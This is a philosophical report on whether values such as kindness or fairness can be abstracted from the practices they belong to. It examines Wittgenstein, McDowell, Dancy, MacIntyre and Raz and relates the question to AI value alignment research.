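# Whether Human Values Can Be Separated from the Practices They Belong To

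## What it would mean to separate a value from a practice

Philosophers disagree about whether a value such as kindness, fairness or mathematical excellence can be separated from the activities in which people exercise it. On one view, the value belongs to the activity, and any definition that leaves out the activity will miss or distort the value. On the opposing view, people can reflect on an activity, work out what they care about in it, and state that as a principle, ranking or formula that holds anywhere. Philosophers and decision theorists have both taken up the question. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently joined them, because they want to build systems that act on human values and need to know what form a value could take inside a machine.

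The evening before a take-home exam is due, a student writes to the teacher to say that the third question makes no sense and to ask for help. The teacher wants to be helpful, and could explain the method on a different problem, clarify the wording, extend the deadline, solve the question, or decline to discuss it until the papers are in. The meaning of the word "helpful" doesn't determine which of these the teacher should do. If the student had asked about ordinary homework, working through the question together would probably have been most helpful.

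Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that we apply the concept of helpfulness by estimating the goals of the person who needs help and then judging whether an action advanced them. That is surely right, but those goals can conflict, and someone still has to weigh them. The student wants to finish by morning, to pass, perhaps to learn the subject, and to hold a qualification that an employer will believe. Solving the question for the student serves the first goal and undermines the last. The teacher has to weigh them by drawing on what exams are for and what an examiner owes the rest of the class.

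Helpfulness might still exist apart from teaching. One could argue that being helpful always means advancing the aims a person would endorse on reflection, without wronging anyone else. Facts about exams would then only inform how a teacher applies that value, much as facts about the weather inform a decision about whether to carry an umbrella. Whether this argument works depends on what counts as a value and what it would take to separate one from a practice.

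### Values, practices and some neighbouring words

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines values as what people care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the word for the concepts people judge with, such as honesty, beauty or health. Most of these are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" and "brave" do. A thin concept such as "better" only evaluates.

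A preference contains much less information than a value. It ranks one option above another, which can mean a disposition to choose that option, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. The student prefers an answer tonight to a fail next week, but the ranking doesn't include the reason. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The ranking is the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure.

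A norm is a shared rule or expectation that guides behaviour, such as the rule that exam candidates work alone. A student can obey this rule without caring about anything it protects. A goal is an outcome that someone tries to bring about, such as passing the exam. Unlike a value such as honesty, a goal can be completed.

Writers on AI often treat values and preferences as the same thing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues annotated 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most of the papers never define values, and they rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise describes explicit discussion of the difference as rare. Some writers defend this approach, and it matters here because it nearly settles in advance whether values can be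 separated from practices. If a value is just a pattern of preferences, then a ranking of options captures it, and a ranking need not mention any practice.

In this report, a practice is a shared, continuing activity with its own standards of doing it well, such as medicine, chess or friendship. The philosopher John Rawls used the word more narrowly in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), for an activity structured by a system of rules defining "offices, roles, moves, penalties, defenses, and so on". His examples were games, rituals, trials and parliaments. Friendship is not a practice in Rawls's sense, because no system of rules defines its offices. The philosopher Thomas Morawetz distinguishes practices like chess and baseball, whose constitutive rules a player must know to play, from practices whose rules are malleable and change with use. An argument that works for baseball may therefore fail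 for friendship, and much of the literature relies on examples from games.

Abstracting a value means stating what it is, or what it requires, in terms that people can use without reference to any particular practice. Operationalising a value means making it definite enough to measure, apply or build into a system. People often do both at once, but they can do either alone. For example, the rule "treat like cases alike" abstracts fairness without specifying anything to measure, while a marking scheme for one history course operationalises good historical writing but is useless outside that course.

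### Four claims

When someone holds that values are inseparable from practices, they may mean any of the following:

- The dependence claim: nobody can specify what a value is without mentioning the practice it belongs to.
- The no-rule claim: no finite set of rules gives the right verdict in every case that falls under a value.
- The insider claim: only someone trained in a practice can tell what its values require.
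- The loss claim: people can abstract a value from its practice, but the abstract version loses too much to guide action well.

Only the dependence claim makes it impossible to say in abstract terms what a value is. If every correct account of good doctoring has to mention medicine, an account that mentions no practice describes something other than good doctoring.

If the no-rule claim is true, no rulebook can be complete, even one whose rules mention the practice. More modest kinds of abstraction are still possible, such as rules that usually hold, a definition that takes judgement to apply, and teaching by example.

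Under the insider claim, a trained person can still write down what they know, but there are limits on who can do the writing and who can check it. These limits are a practical obstacle, though a serious one for a regulator or an engineer outside the trade.

The loss claim is in tension with the dependence claim because it implies that a value can be abstracted from its practice. Anyone who says the abstract version of a value is a poor copy has granted that there is an abstract version, at least of what the value requires.

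### Why the claims are independent

Chess shows that something can depend entirely on a practice and still fit into a rule. Two pieces of wood can change places on any table, but this is castling only if people are playing chess. Rawls similarly observed that anyone can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood, but nobody can steal a base or strike out except in a game of baseball.

Yet the rule for castling is complete, so the no-rule claim fails here. Under the Laws of Chess issued by FIDE (2022), the game's international federation, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook then goes to the square the king has just crossed. A player loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and cannot castle with a rook that has moved. The player also cannot castle while any piece stands between the king and the rook, or while an enemy piece attacks the square the king stands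 on, crosses or lands on. A beginner with the rulebook can check whether a grandmaster castled legally, so the insider claim fails too. But the rule does not abstract castling from chess, since it is defined in terms of kings and rooks throughout.

Castling is a move, not a value, and the same rulebook gives a different impression when it covers the conduct of arbiters. In the preface, FIDE concedes that the Laws "cannot cover all possible situations" and tells arbiters to reason from analogous situations that the Laws do regulate. It adds that too detailed a rule might deprive an arbiter of the freedom to find a solution that fairness and the special facts of the case call for. This worry that more rules would make arbiters' decisions worse is closer to the loss claim than to the no-rule claim, for which people sometimes cite such passages. The preface is weaker evidence for the no-rule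 claim than it looks, because FIDE has not shown that no set of rules could get every case right.

Some acts don't depend on a practice in the way that castling does. Rawls contrasted the baseball cases with a person deciding whether to tell someone who is fatally ill what the illness is. The illness, the question and the answer can all be described whether or not any rule or practice covers them. He counted promising and punishment, however, as clear cases of practices. The dependence claim could therefore be true of some values and false of others. Keeping one's word and mathematical excellence look like candidates for dependence. Kindness to a dying person is much harder to place, because people can apparently be kind to one another without having set up a practice that kindness belongs to.

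Some skills that people cannot put into words do not depend on a shared practice, and riding a bicycle is one of them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that there are things people know but cannot tell, and that skills are a striking example. Someone can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. But a castaway who found a bicycle on the beach could learn to ride it without a community of cyclists to set the standard, because falling off would be enough to show when they had failed.

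The bicycle example also shows that experts' inability to say how they do something does not prove that no rule could capture it. Engineers can record a rider's steering and recover much of the control rule that the rider follows without knowing it. It also does not support the insider claim that only experts can judge the skill, since a bystander who has never ridden can see who stays up. Both conclusions need a further argument.

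The insider claim can be true even when the no-rule claim is false. Suppose surgeons agreed on a short rule that settled, in every case, whether to operate, and one of its conditions was that the abdomen feels rigid. Only someone trained to feel for rigidity could tell whether a given patient met that condition.

The best illustration of the loss claim is transparency, a value that almost everyone can state in general terms. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* traces how transparency came to mean only the self-reporting of information when people implemented it. This happened partly because there were limits on what anyone could force companies to do, and partly because the meaning of the word shifted. The paper describes a constant movement back and forth between principle and practice, in which the principle itself changed. Outsiders could follow all of this, and anyone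 could say what transparency is without mentioning a particular practice, but some of its meaning was still lost in implementation. The case is suggestive evidence for the loss claim at best, because the loss came when people operationalised the value, and they might have done so better.

### Where the question comes up

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* briefly states the thesis. The review is an annual survey of work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. Its entry "Aligning to context" describes a programme that would fit AI directly to the role of participant, collaborator or adviser in good human practices, instead of giving it goals, rules or a utility function (numbers assigned to options to represent an agent's preferences among them). The programme's premise is that human values are "impossible or impractical to abstract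 from concrete practices", and that many classical problems of AI alignment come from a mistake about what kind of thing a value is.

In that sentence, "impossible" requires something like the dependence claim, but "impractical" requires only the insider claim or the loss claim, and evidence for either of those does not support "impossible". The surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry, so the phrase is best read as a label for a family of views. The entry's list of names includes Edelman and Zhi-Xuan, who both work on explicit representations of values, which suggests that neither thinks abstraction is flatly impossible. Arb Research estimated that the programme has about five full-time workers, compared with more than 500 in the mainstream work of adjusting models after their initial training. *Societal and technological progress* proposes a related "appropriateness framework",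 which treats an AI system's failures as behaviour unfit for its context rather than as departures from an abstract ideal.

Philosophers have long disputed whether values can be separated from practices. Aristotle warned against expecting the exactness of mathematics in ethics. In 1979 John McDowell argued that no set of rules could fully capture a good person's judgement. Alasdair MacIntyre held that some goods exist only within shared practices, and that only people with experience of a practice can recognise them. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, treated values as results of inquiry into practical problems, open to revision like other results.

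Against them, defenders of reflection hold that people can adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, then apply the principles elsewhere. Many decision theorists hold that a utility function can represent what an agent values, provided the agent's preferences are consistent enough. Edelman and colleagues seek a middle course through thick models of value, which are structured representations that keep a value's reasons and social meaning attached to it. *After Orthogonality*, a February 2026 essay in The Gradient, rejects goals as the basis of rational action. It proposes that agents choose as a mathematician or a friend does, by asking what would be an excellent contribution to the practice they are already in.

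## The argument that good judgement cannot be written down as rules

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that we should not expect the same precision from every kind of reasoning, just as we do not expect it from every craft. His evidence was that good things often harm the people who have them. Wealth has ruined some men and courage has killed others, so advice to be brave holds only for the most part. In a later chapter on equity, he applied the point to law. Laws use general language, and sometimes a case comes up that the lawgiver did not foresee. An equitable judge then corrects the law as the lawgiver would have done. Aristotle compared this kind of judgement to the lead ruler used by masons on Lesbos, which bends to fit the stone.

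These remarks don't yet show that good judgement can't be written down as rules. In chess, it is true only for the most part that a king moves one square at a time, but the one exception is castling, which FIDE's rulebook states in full. A generalisation with exceptions may just be part of a longer rule. Aristotle did think it was impossible to lay down a law about some matters, but the failure of one law doesn't show that a longer one would fail too. John McDowell, who took up Aristotle's view in 1979, sought support for it in an argument about arithmetic by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

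### The pupil who writes 1004

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to write out series of numbers on command. At the order "+1" the pupil writes the natural numbers, and at "+2" the even numbers. He has passed tests up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue "+2" beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil doesn't understand, because he thinks he went on in the same way.

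The teacher can't refute the pupil by repeating the old examples, because they fit the pupil's series as well as the teacher's. The teacher's rule is f(n) = n + 2 for every n. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The pupil's rule is then g(n) = n + 2 when n is below 1000, n + 4 from 1000 up to 2000, and so on. Both rules give the same result for every number in the exercises, as would countless other rules that differ for larger numbers.

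Wittgenstein argues that the teacher's intention does not explain why 1002 is the right answer. He accepts that the teacher meant 1002, in the sense that the teacher would have said "1002" if somebody had asked. But the teacher did not have every step in mind, since he would also have had to think of 1868 coming after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end. The teacher might answer that all the steps follow from a single thought he had, that the pupil should always write the next number but one. But that is just another sentence, and the pupil and the teacher can disagree about what follows from it after 1000.

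The teacher might give the pupil a rule for applying the rule, such as "the gap between neighbouring numbers must stay the same". A pupil who misread "add 2" can misread "stay the same" to match, and then he needs a third rule to explain the second. As Wittgenstein put it, "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". If following a rule always required first following another rule for applying it, nobody could follow any rule without first following infinitely many. People do follow rules, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another.

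It doesn't help either to suppose that a mechanism in the pupil's mind produces the right numbers. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, points out that the evidence for such a mechanism is always a finite stretch of behaviour, and the pupil could still go astray later. Wittgenstein observed that people talk as if a machine already contained all its future movements, and forget that its parts can bend or melt. Anyone who calls a jam a malfunction already has a standard for what the machine should have done, which is what the mechanism was supposed to provide.

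Wittgenstein's answer is that training and custom stop the regress. People learn to react to a signpost in a certain way, and they count as following it only because signposts have a regular use. The order "add 3" settles every step for people with ordinary schooling, in the sense that they all take the same step at the same point. If someone keeps asking them to justify a step, they run out of reasons and can only say that this is what they do. Wittgenstein concluded that obeying a rule is a practice. If it were a private matter, thinking one was obeying a rule would be the same as obeying it, and the pupil could never be wrong about 1004.

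McDowell thinks 1002 is objectively correct for anyone who shares our way of going on, and not merely because most people agree on it. He quotes the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who listed what this sharing involves, including common interests and feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of "what is similar to what else". Cavell found it terrifying that speech and sanity rest on nothing more than this.

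### What the pupil proves about values

Wittgenstein's argument does not rule out a finite set of rules that settles every case of kindness. If it did, it would also rule out such a rule for adding 2. Yet "Add 2" is short and gives exactly one answer for every number, and people who have learned it don't quarrel over how to apply it. The argument does show that no rule applies itself. Like the laws of chess, a written code of ethics would need readers who already share a sense of how to use it.

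The argument doesn't establish the dependence claim either. The rule "add 2" depends on the very general practice of counting and calculating, and it works as well in a laboratory as at a market stall. In the same way, a definition of kindness might depend on the practice of speaking English without depending on nursing or friendship. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever similarly object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) that if the argument counts against principles, it does so wherever anyone applies a concept. They add that followers of Kant needn't worry if his supreme moral principle turns out to be in no worse a position than a basic law of logic. Robert Brandom accepts the regress but still thinks that people can put much of what is implicit in a practice into words.

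McDowell acknowledges in a note that mathematics, unlike ethics, has no hard cases, by which he means disagreements about whether a concept applies that argument can't resolve. He calls this a significant fact. He uses Wittgenstein only to argue that the lack of a formula is no sign that a judgement is arbitrary. Suppose two people disagree about whether a remark was cruel, their arguments run out, and one of them says, "You simply aren't seeing it." A critic may reply that either the speaker has a formula for cruelty that nobody has yet spelled out, or there is nothing to see and the speaker is merely deciding how to use a word. McDowell answers that the critic is wrong to assume a formula would rest on something firmer than shared responses, since even "add 2" rests on them.

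That answers the critic well, but it shows only that the no-rule claim could be true. McDowell needs something else to show that it is true of values.

### Kindness as a way of seeing

McDowell starts from a kind person, someone who can be relied on to act kindly when the situation calls for it. Such a person acts kindly because they notice that the situation requires it, whereas a lioness defends her cubs from blind instinct. Kindness is therefore a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement, which McDowell is willing to call knowledge and even a form of perception. A kind person need not have the word "kind", and may simply think of the act as the thing to do.

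The sensitivity has to extend beyond other people's feelings. A teacher who raises one student's mark to spare their feelings has been gentle, but has wronged the rest of the class. If real kindness leads only to right conduct, a kind person must also notice when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, and noticing this is part of fairness. The same applies to any other virtue that might be relevant. McDowell concludes that the names of the virtues refer to different uses of a single ability to see what a situation requires, not to separate skills.

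One might try to write down what a good person knows in the form of what Aristotle's readers call a practical syllogism. The major premise is a general claim about how to live, such as that one should comfort a friend in trouble. The minor premise is that this friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. The conclusion is to go and comfort the friend, even if it means missing a pleasant party. If all of a good person's decisions worked like this, the major premises together would make up a code that anyone able to recognise the facts could apply.

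But the same two premises would also explain why someone comforted a friend when they should have been doing something else. Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, gives the example of a driver who stops on the way home to push a stranger's car out of a snow bank. Stopping is kind, but it would be terrible if the driver were taking a badly injured friend to hospital, even though the driver would have the same wish to help and the stranger would be just as stuck. The syllogism leaves out the difference between the two cases. That difference belongs to the driver's whole conception of how to live, which picks out one fact as the one that matters.

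A ranking of concerns would supply what is missing, and McDowell considers both a single ranking and a set of rankings for different types of situation. He rejects both because he thinks nobody could draw them up in advance for every situation that might arise. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike its own author as wrong. This need not mean that the author had changed their mind, since the code may never have captured what they thought.

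McDowell offers little argument for this. He cites Aristotle and says that an unprejudiced person should find it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook could be codified. The best evidence for him is probably that cases keep arising which actual codes handle badly. This is strong evidence against short codes and weaker evidence against very long ones. Wallace thinks that McDowell misrepresents Kantians, who never supposed that anyone could apply their principles mechanically. People who accept a principle of helpfulness still need judgement and imagination to work out what would truly help in a given situation and culture. Wallace also doubts that principles have to describe a whole way of life. They might only limit how people may pursue their various ends, and a thoughtful adult might be able to state those limits in general terms.

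The second point is the stronger objection to McDowell. The first defends principles by admitting that they don't settle cases on their own, and McDowell could agree with that. The teacher in the exam case already had the principle "be helpful" and still didn't know what to do.

### Silencing

McDowell also denies that a good person decides by weighing the reasons on each side. When courage requires someone to stand firm in danger, he thinks the reasons to stay "silence" the risk of death, so that for a truly brave person it is no reason to run at all. Someone who counts the risk as a reason to run, but finds the reasons to stay stronger, has in his view only self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue.

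McDowell qualifies this in a note, which makes it less reckless than it sounds. Whether courage requires standing firm depends partly on how grave the risk is and how much is at stake. The danger therefore counts while the person is taking in the situation, and stops counting only once it is clear what has to be done. Even then, the person still cares whether they live.

Silencing would defeat a scoring rule that gave danger a fixed negative weight and added it to the other considerations. A more complicated rule could set the weight to zero under certain conditions, but whether anyone could list all those conditions is the original question. It is also unclear how often silencing happens. In *Virtues and rules*, Chappell mentions William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must choose which of her children will die, and remarks that she wouldn't be much of a mother if she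 found the choice straightforward. McDowell doesn't say that good judgement is effortless, and he allows that some situations offer no satisfactory way to act. Still, it would be strange to say that Sophie's love for one child silences her reason to save the other.

### Who can see what kindness requires

McDowell comes closer to making the insider claim than to proving the no-rule claim. He holds that nobody can fully understand a virtuous person's actions without grasping, essentially from within, how that person sees things. An outsider who lists a kind person's separate concerns will miss the consistency in the kind person's actions. But he allows that an outsider can appreciate what it is like to be inside another way of thinking if their own is similar enough.

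The way people teach morality fits this argument. A child learns kindness from a few examples, with some explanation of why each was the thing to do, and can then handle new cases. McDowell thinks that shared human nature and a shared way of life make this possible. He finds it harder to believe that the child guesses a universal formula that none of the teachers could state. However, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have argued that nobody could learn a moral concept from a few examples unless its cases shared a pattern.

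Wallace suggests that the best model for McDowell's good person is a connoisseur of wine. Connoisseurs can say why this claret is good and that one is thin, so they are not relying on bare intuition. But they have no list of principles that picks out good wine in general, and beginners can't check their verdicts against one. Wallace sees two difficulties in extending this to ethics. First, people trust connoisseurs largely because connoisseurs agree with one another, and in modern societies people who all seem decent disagree widely about what morality requires. McDowell could say that there are several moral communities, each with its own trained judges, but this leads to the second difficulty. Morality is supposed to bind even people who have not acquired the taste for it, and it is hard to see why anyone outside a given community should care what its judges think, any more than they must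 care about twelve-tone music or darts.

Neither difficulty refutes the insider claim, because trained people might see something that nobody else can, even if they disagree about it and nobody else listens. But their disagreement weakens the evidence that they are seeing anything, and it leaves an outsider with no good way to choose between them.

### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy bases his argument against principles on holism about reasons, the view that a fact which favours an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue.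 That fact is then no reason at all to believe it is red, not even an outweighed one.

Dancy finds the same thing in reasons for action. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can be the reason to do it if someone is protesting against a law that meddles in private life. A promise usually gives a reason to keep it, but the case of someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises is much less clear. Ridge and McKeever use a funny remark to show how other facts can affect a reason. The remark's humour can be a reason to make it, provided the audience will appreciate it. A sombre mood that needs lifting may strengthen that reason, but if the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all.

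Dancy applies holism to values too. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but he thinks that this is no reason to do it for a torturer at work. Roger Crisp holds that the virtues always count in favour of an act and that only lesser considerations vary in whether they do. He could say that wiping the torturer's brow is good in one way, but that the horror of the torture outweighs this. The example can't settle the disagreement, because both views can account for it.

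Even if Dancy is right about every case, it doesn't follow that good judgement can't be written down as rules. A rule can specify when a reason changes sides, as in his own drug example: if something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red when you haven't taken the drug, and a reason to believe it is blue when you have. Ridge and McKeever add that Kant arguably treated happiness this way, as counting in an act's favour only when the moral law permits it, and they defend principles that allow reasons to vary. Dancy has replied that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". But the rule for the drug is not an accident, because the drug's effect explains why the rule holds.

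Dancy has a better argument about what happens when people repair a principle. Someone proposes that a promise is always a reason to act, and then meets a promise to do something immoral. They add an exception, and then meet a promise made under duress. Dancy says that these repairs have no obvious stopping point, which is true but doesn't show that they have none. He also says that the repaired principle no longer states a reason, because the absence of duress enables a promise to count in favour of acting but doesn't itself count in favour. That distinction seems right, but it needn't trouble anyone who only wants a reliable rule. A magistrate could work well from a list of reasons and enabling conditions without distinguishing between them.

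His stronger claim is that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, even if some are true. He compares an experienced judge of conduct with a competent speaker of English, who understands "and" in both "two and two make four" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder" without a core meaning to refer back to. Similarly, the judge knows many kinds of difference that cruelty can make. Past cases suggest what to look for in a new one, but they don't determine the answer.

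Dancy's stronger claim, which is about what a judge needs to have in mind, could be true even if a complete moral code existed, as long as good judges could manage without it. Ridge and McKeever point out that people can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar is a matter of rules. The claim that good judgement cannot be written down as rules is about what a code could contain, so evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other. Some philosophers hold much weaker views than Dancy. Garrett Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weak particularism on which some considerations count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Chappell gives an example of the second kind, that an act would be the torture of babies. It is hard to think of circumstances in which that would count in the act's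 favour.

### Rules in the service of a craft

Chappell thinks opponents of rules have too narrow an idea of what a rule is. Rules can be absolute or hold only when other things are equal, and they can be as vague as "play nicely" or as specific as "don't throw your drinks over people". They can guide a person's deliberation, or merely explain afterwards why the person was right. The complaint about mechanical rule-following best fits someone who consciously applies an absolute, specific rule, like a man who insists on paying a library fine when obviously nobody minds.

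Even that sort of rule-following can be admirable. The Carthaginians sent the Roman general Marcus Atilius Regulus home with a treaty proposal, after making him swear to win the Senate's approval or return to die. He did not try to persuade the Senate, and went back to Carthage to face death by torture. The poet Horace described him pushing past his relatives as calmly as if he were off to the country after settling a client's lawsuit. Most commentators have admired him for it.

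Chappell models the relation between rules and virtues on crafts such as bridle-making. Bridle-makers have many rules, about the strength of leather, the shape of a horse's mouth and the customs of their workshop. They follow these rules in order to make good bridles, not for the rules' own sake. Some of the rules are unbreakable, because anyone who tried to make a bridle out of soap bubbles would no longer be making bridles. The rules of poetry are looser, and a good poet may break the metre on purpose. Chappell expects virtues to vary in the same way. Justice relies heavily on stated rules and love relies on them less. People who try to be self-forgetful by asking what the self-forgetful act would be are sure to fail. If so, the claim that good judgement cannot be written down as rules may be more plausible for love than for justice.

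Chappell also argues, less successfully, that every reason already amounts to a rule, because whatever is a reason in one situation must be a reason in any situation exactly like it. On this view, Dancy and his opponents differ only over how finely to draw the rules. But a rule that covers only exact duplicates of a situation has to include everything about it, relevant or not, and nobody could write such a rule down or use it in a new case. The dispute is about what people can write down, so this difference matters a great deal.

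Defeasible rules, which hold unless something defeats them, are a more useful compromise. As Ridge and McKeever report, Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as saying that if an act is a lie, and "that's it", then the act is wrong. "That's it" means that no other principle takes over, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong in normal conditions. Conditions are abnormal when a murderer at the door asks where your friend is, or when people are playing a game in which deceiving each other is part of the fun. In the game, lying is acceptable because the rule against it has lost its point, not because something outweighs the rule.

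McDowell could accept nearly all of this. He allows approximate generalisations, and examples followed by an "and so on" for a listener who has understood the point. He would ask how anyone knows that "that's it", or that conditions are normal, and would answer that they know by the same sensitivity he has been describing. If someone wrote a further rule for telling when conditions are normal, he would expect its terms to produce more hard cases. Holton also accepts a version of the no-rule claim. He thinks that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

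Absolute rules are harder for McDowell to explain. If a ban on torture gives the right verdict in every case it covers, then at least one part of a moral outlook can be written down as a rule. He could reply that people dispute what counts as torture, and that a decent person doesn't consult the ban because they never consider torturing anyone. Chappell agrees that most atrocities are unthinkable to a virtuous person. But a rule can be correct whether or not good people need to consult it, and a moral code could contain many such rules even if nobody could complete it.

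## The argument that values exist only within shared practices

Even if someone completed a moral code, its terms might make sense only inside particular activities, as the rule for castling makes sense only in chess. The best arguments for the dependence claim therefore start, unlike McDowell's, from acts, goods and concepts that seem to need a shared activity in order to exist. Their defenders then try to show that much of what people value depends on shared activities in the same way.

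### Acts that need a practice

Rawls pointed out that some rules only sum up experience. A rule of thumb against telling dying people the truth would be one of these, and anyone could drop it when it seemed wrong. The rules of a practice, by contrast, come before the cases they apply to. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because he thought it would be best on this occasion, people would take it as a joke. Similarly, people could not have arrived at the rule of keeping promises by noticing that it was usually best to keep them, because there were no promises until people understood that one keeps them.

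Nobody can say what breaking a promise is without mentioning promising. This establishes the dependence claim for certain acts, but extending it to values requires a further argument. In Rawls's own example of punishment, the act depends on the practice, but the value that justifies the practice doesn't. A boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people put other people in jail, the father may say that it protects good people from bad ones. The first answer makes no sense without courts and laws, while the second appeals to safety, which anyone can describe without mentioning a court.

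Rawls also suspected that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and that his idea fitted law better than more complex moral arguments. A defender of the dependence claim for values has to find goods, not just moves, that exist only because of a practice.

### Goods inside a practice

Alasdair MacIntyre looked for values in activities such as chess, physics and painting. In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) compared lists of virtues from Homer, Aristotle, the New Testament, Jane Austen and Benjamin Franklin. The lists barely agree. Homer counted physical strength as a virtue, the New Testament praises a humility that Aristotle seems to have thought a vice, and Franklin added cleanliness and silence. MacIntyre believed he could still find a single concept of virtue in this history, but that explaining it required a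 special sense of the word "practice".

In his sense, a practice must be a "coherent and complex" activity. Architecture, farming and the game of football qualify, but bricklaying, planting turnips and throwing a football with skill are too simple, as is tic-tac-toe. The activity must also be cooperative and socially established, which excludes a game that a child has just made up. Chess is cooperative even though the players are opponents, because they have to follow the same rules and respect the same kind of achievement.

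The activity also has standards of excellence that are "partially definitive" of it, so a person who ignored them entirely would be doing something else. Beginners have to accept these standards before they can fully understand them. For example, a new listener who won't admit that they judge music badly will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets. By trying to meet the standards, people achieve goods internal to the activity.

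Finally, the effort extends what people can do and changes their idea of what they are trying to do. Medieval painters of saints made icons, and nobody asked whether the face looked like the real St Peter. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century made recognisable likenesses of particular people. According to MacIntyre, Rembrandt then turned the likeness itself into a new kind of icon, which earlier painters could not have conceived of. He concluded that neither painting nor physics has a goal fixed for all time.

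His best-known example explains what an internal good is. An adult wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but badly wants sweets. The adult offers fifty cents' worth of sweets for a game each week, and as much again for a win, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. While the child plays only for sweets, they have every reason to cheat if it will work. In time, one hopes, the child discovers the goods internal to chess, its analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity, and wants to excel at the game. Cheating would then defeat the child's own aim. Sweets, like the money and prestige that adults get from chess, are external goods, which can always be obtained in other ways.

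MacIntyre gave two reasons for calling the other goods internal. The first, a version of the dependence claim, is that people can specify these goods only in terms of chess "or some other game of that specific kind", with examples from such games. The second, a version of the insider claim, is that people can recognise them only through experience of taking part. He later relaxed the insider claim a little, allowing that someone "willing to learn systematically what the painter has to teach" may be a competent judge of painting.

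MacIntyre seems to be right about chess. "Strategic imagination" would apply equally well to a general or a trial lawyer, and he admitted that such phrases fall short of what he meant. But by adding "or some other game of that specific kind", he conceded more than it appears. If the Asian board game go is of the same kind, then some description of the good covers both games, and one can ask whether a slightly wider description would cover mathematics too. At some point the description will be too wide to help anyone recognise the good. The dependence claim and the loss claim differ over whether that happens as soon as the description extends beyond chess or only when it is much wider, and the chess example can't settle the question.

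### Honesty at the chessboard

MacIntyre provisionally defined a virtue as an acquired quality that tends to enable people to achieve the goods internal to practices, and without which they effectively can't. He concluded that every practice needs honesty, courage and justice. Players who cheat never find out how good they are, people who can't bear criticism don't improve, and people who never risk failure achieve little. A professor who marks two students on their papers and a third for having blue eyes creates a different relationship with the third, whether he wants to or not.

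However, if every practice needs honesty, then honesty doesn't belong to any one practice. MacIntyre noted that Lutheran pietists taught their children always to tell everyone the truth, while traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell it to strangers, who might use it for witchcraft. Many families today expect children to lie about a great-aunt's new hat. He regarded all three as codes of the same virtue. His definition of virtue refers to practices in general rather than to any particular practice, so it could apply almost anywhere. He also said that people exercise virtues outside practices. His argument therefore supports the dependence claim much better for excellence in chess than for honesty.

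Practices also need institutions. Chess has clubs and medicine has hospitals, and these have to raise money and distribute power and status. Money, power and status usually go to one person at another's expense, whereas everyone in cricket gained when W. G. Grace found a new way of batting. MacIntyre thought that institutions therefore always threaten to corrupt the practices they support, and that a practice's members can protect it only if enough of them are just, brave and truthful. A surgeon whose hospital profits from each operation may need courage to advise a patient against one. A vicious person can still be a great violinist, but relies on other people's virtues to keep music going.

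MacIntyre expected people in a society without the virtues to recognise only external goods, and thought that Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a people in Uganda, confirmed this. The account is poor evidence because the Ik were starving when Turnbull lived among them, and the linguist Bernd Heine later disputed much of what Turnbull wrote.

### How opera created a kind of excellence

The philosopher of law Joseph Raz (2001) argued in *The Practice of Value* that some values exist only if, at some time, people have engaged in a social practice that sustains them. People sustain a value when they act roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they believe acting this way is worthwhile. They needn't understand the value correctly. The practices that sustain the value of opera include going to performances, training singers, listening to recordings and arguing about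 them.

Opera began around 1600. To know what an opera is, one has to know something about what makes an opera good, such as that the words and music should enrich each other's meaning. This standard is part of the art form, so the people who created opera also created a new kind of excellence. Raz likewise thought it odd to suppose that Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had always existed unnoticed.

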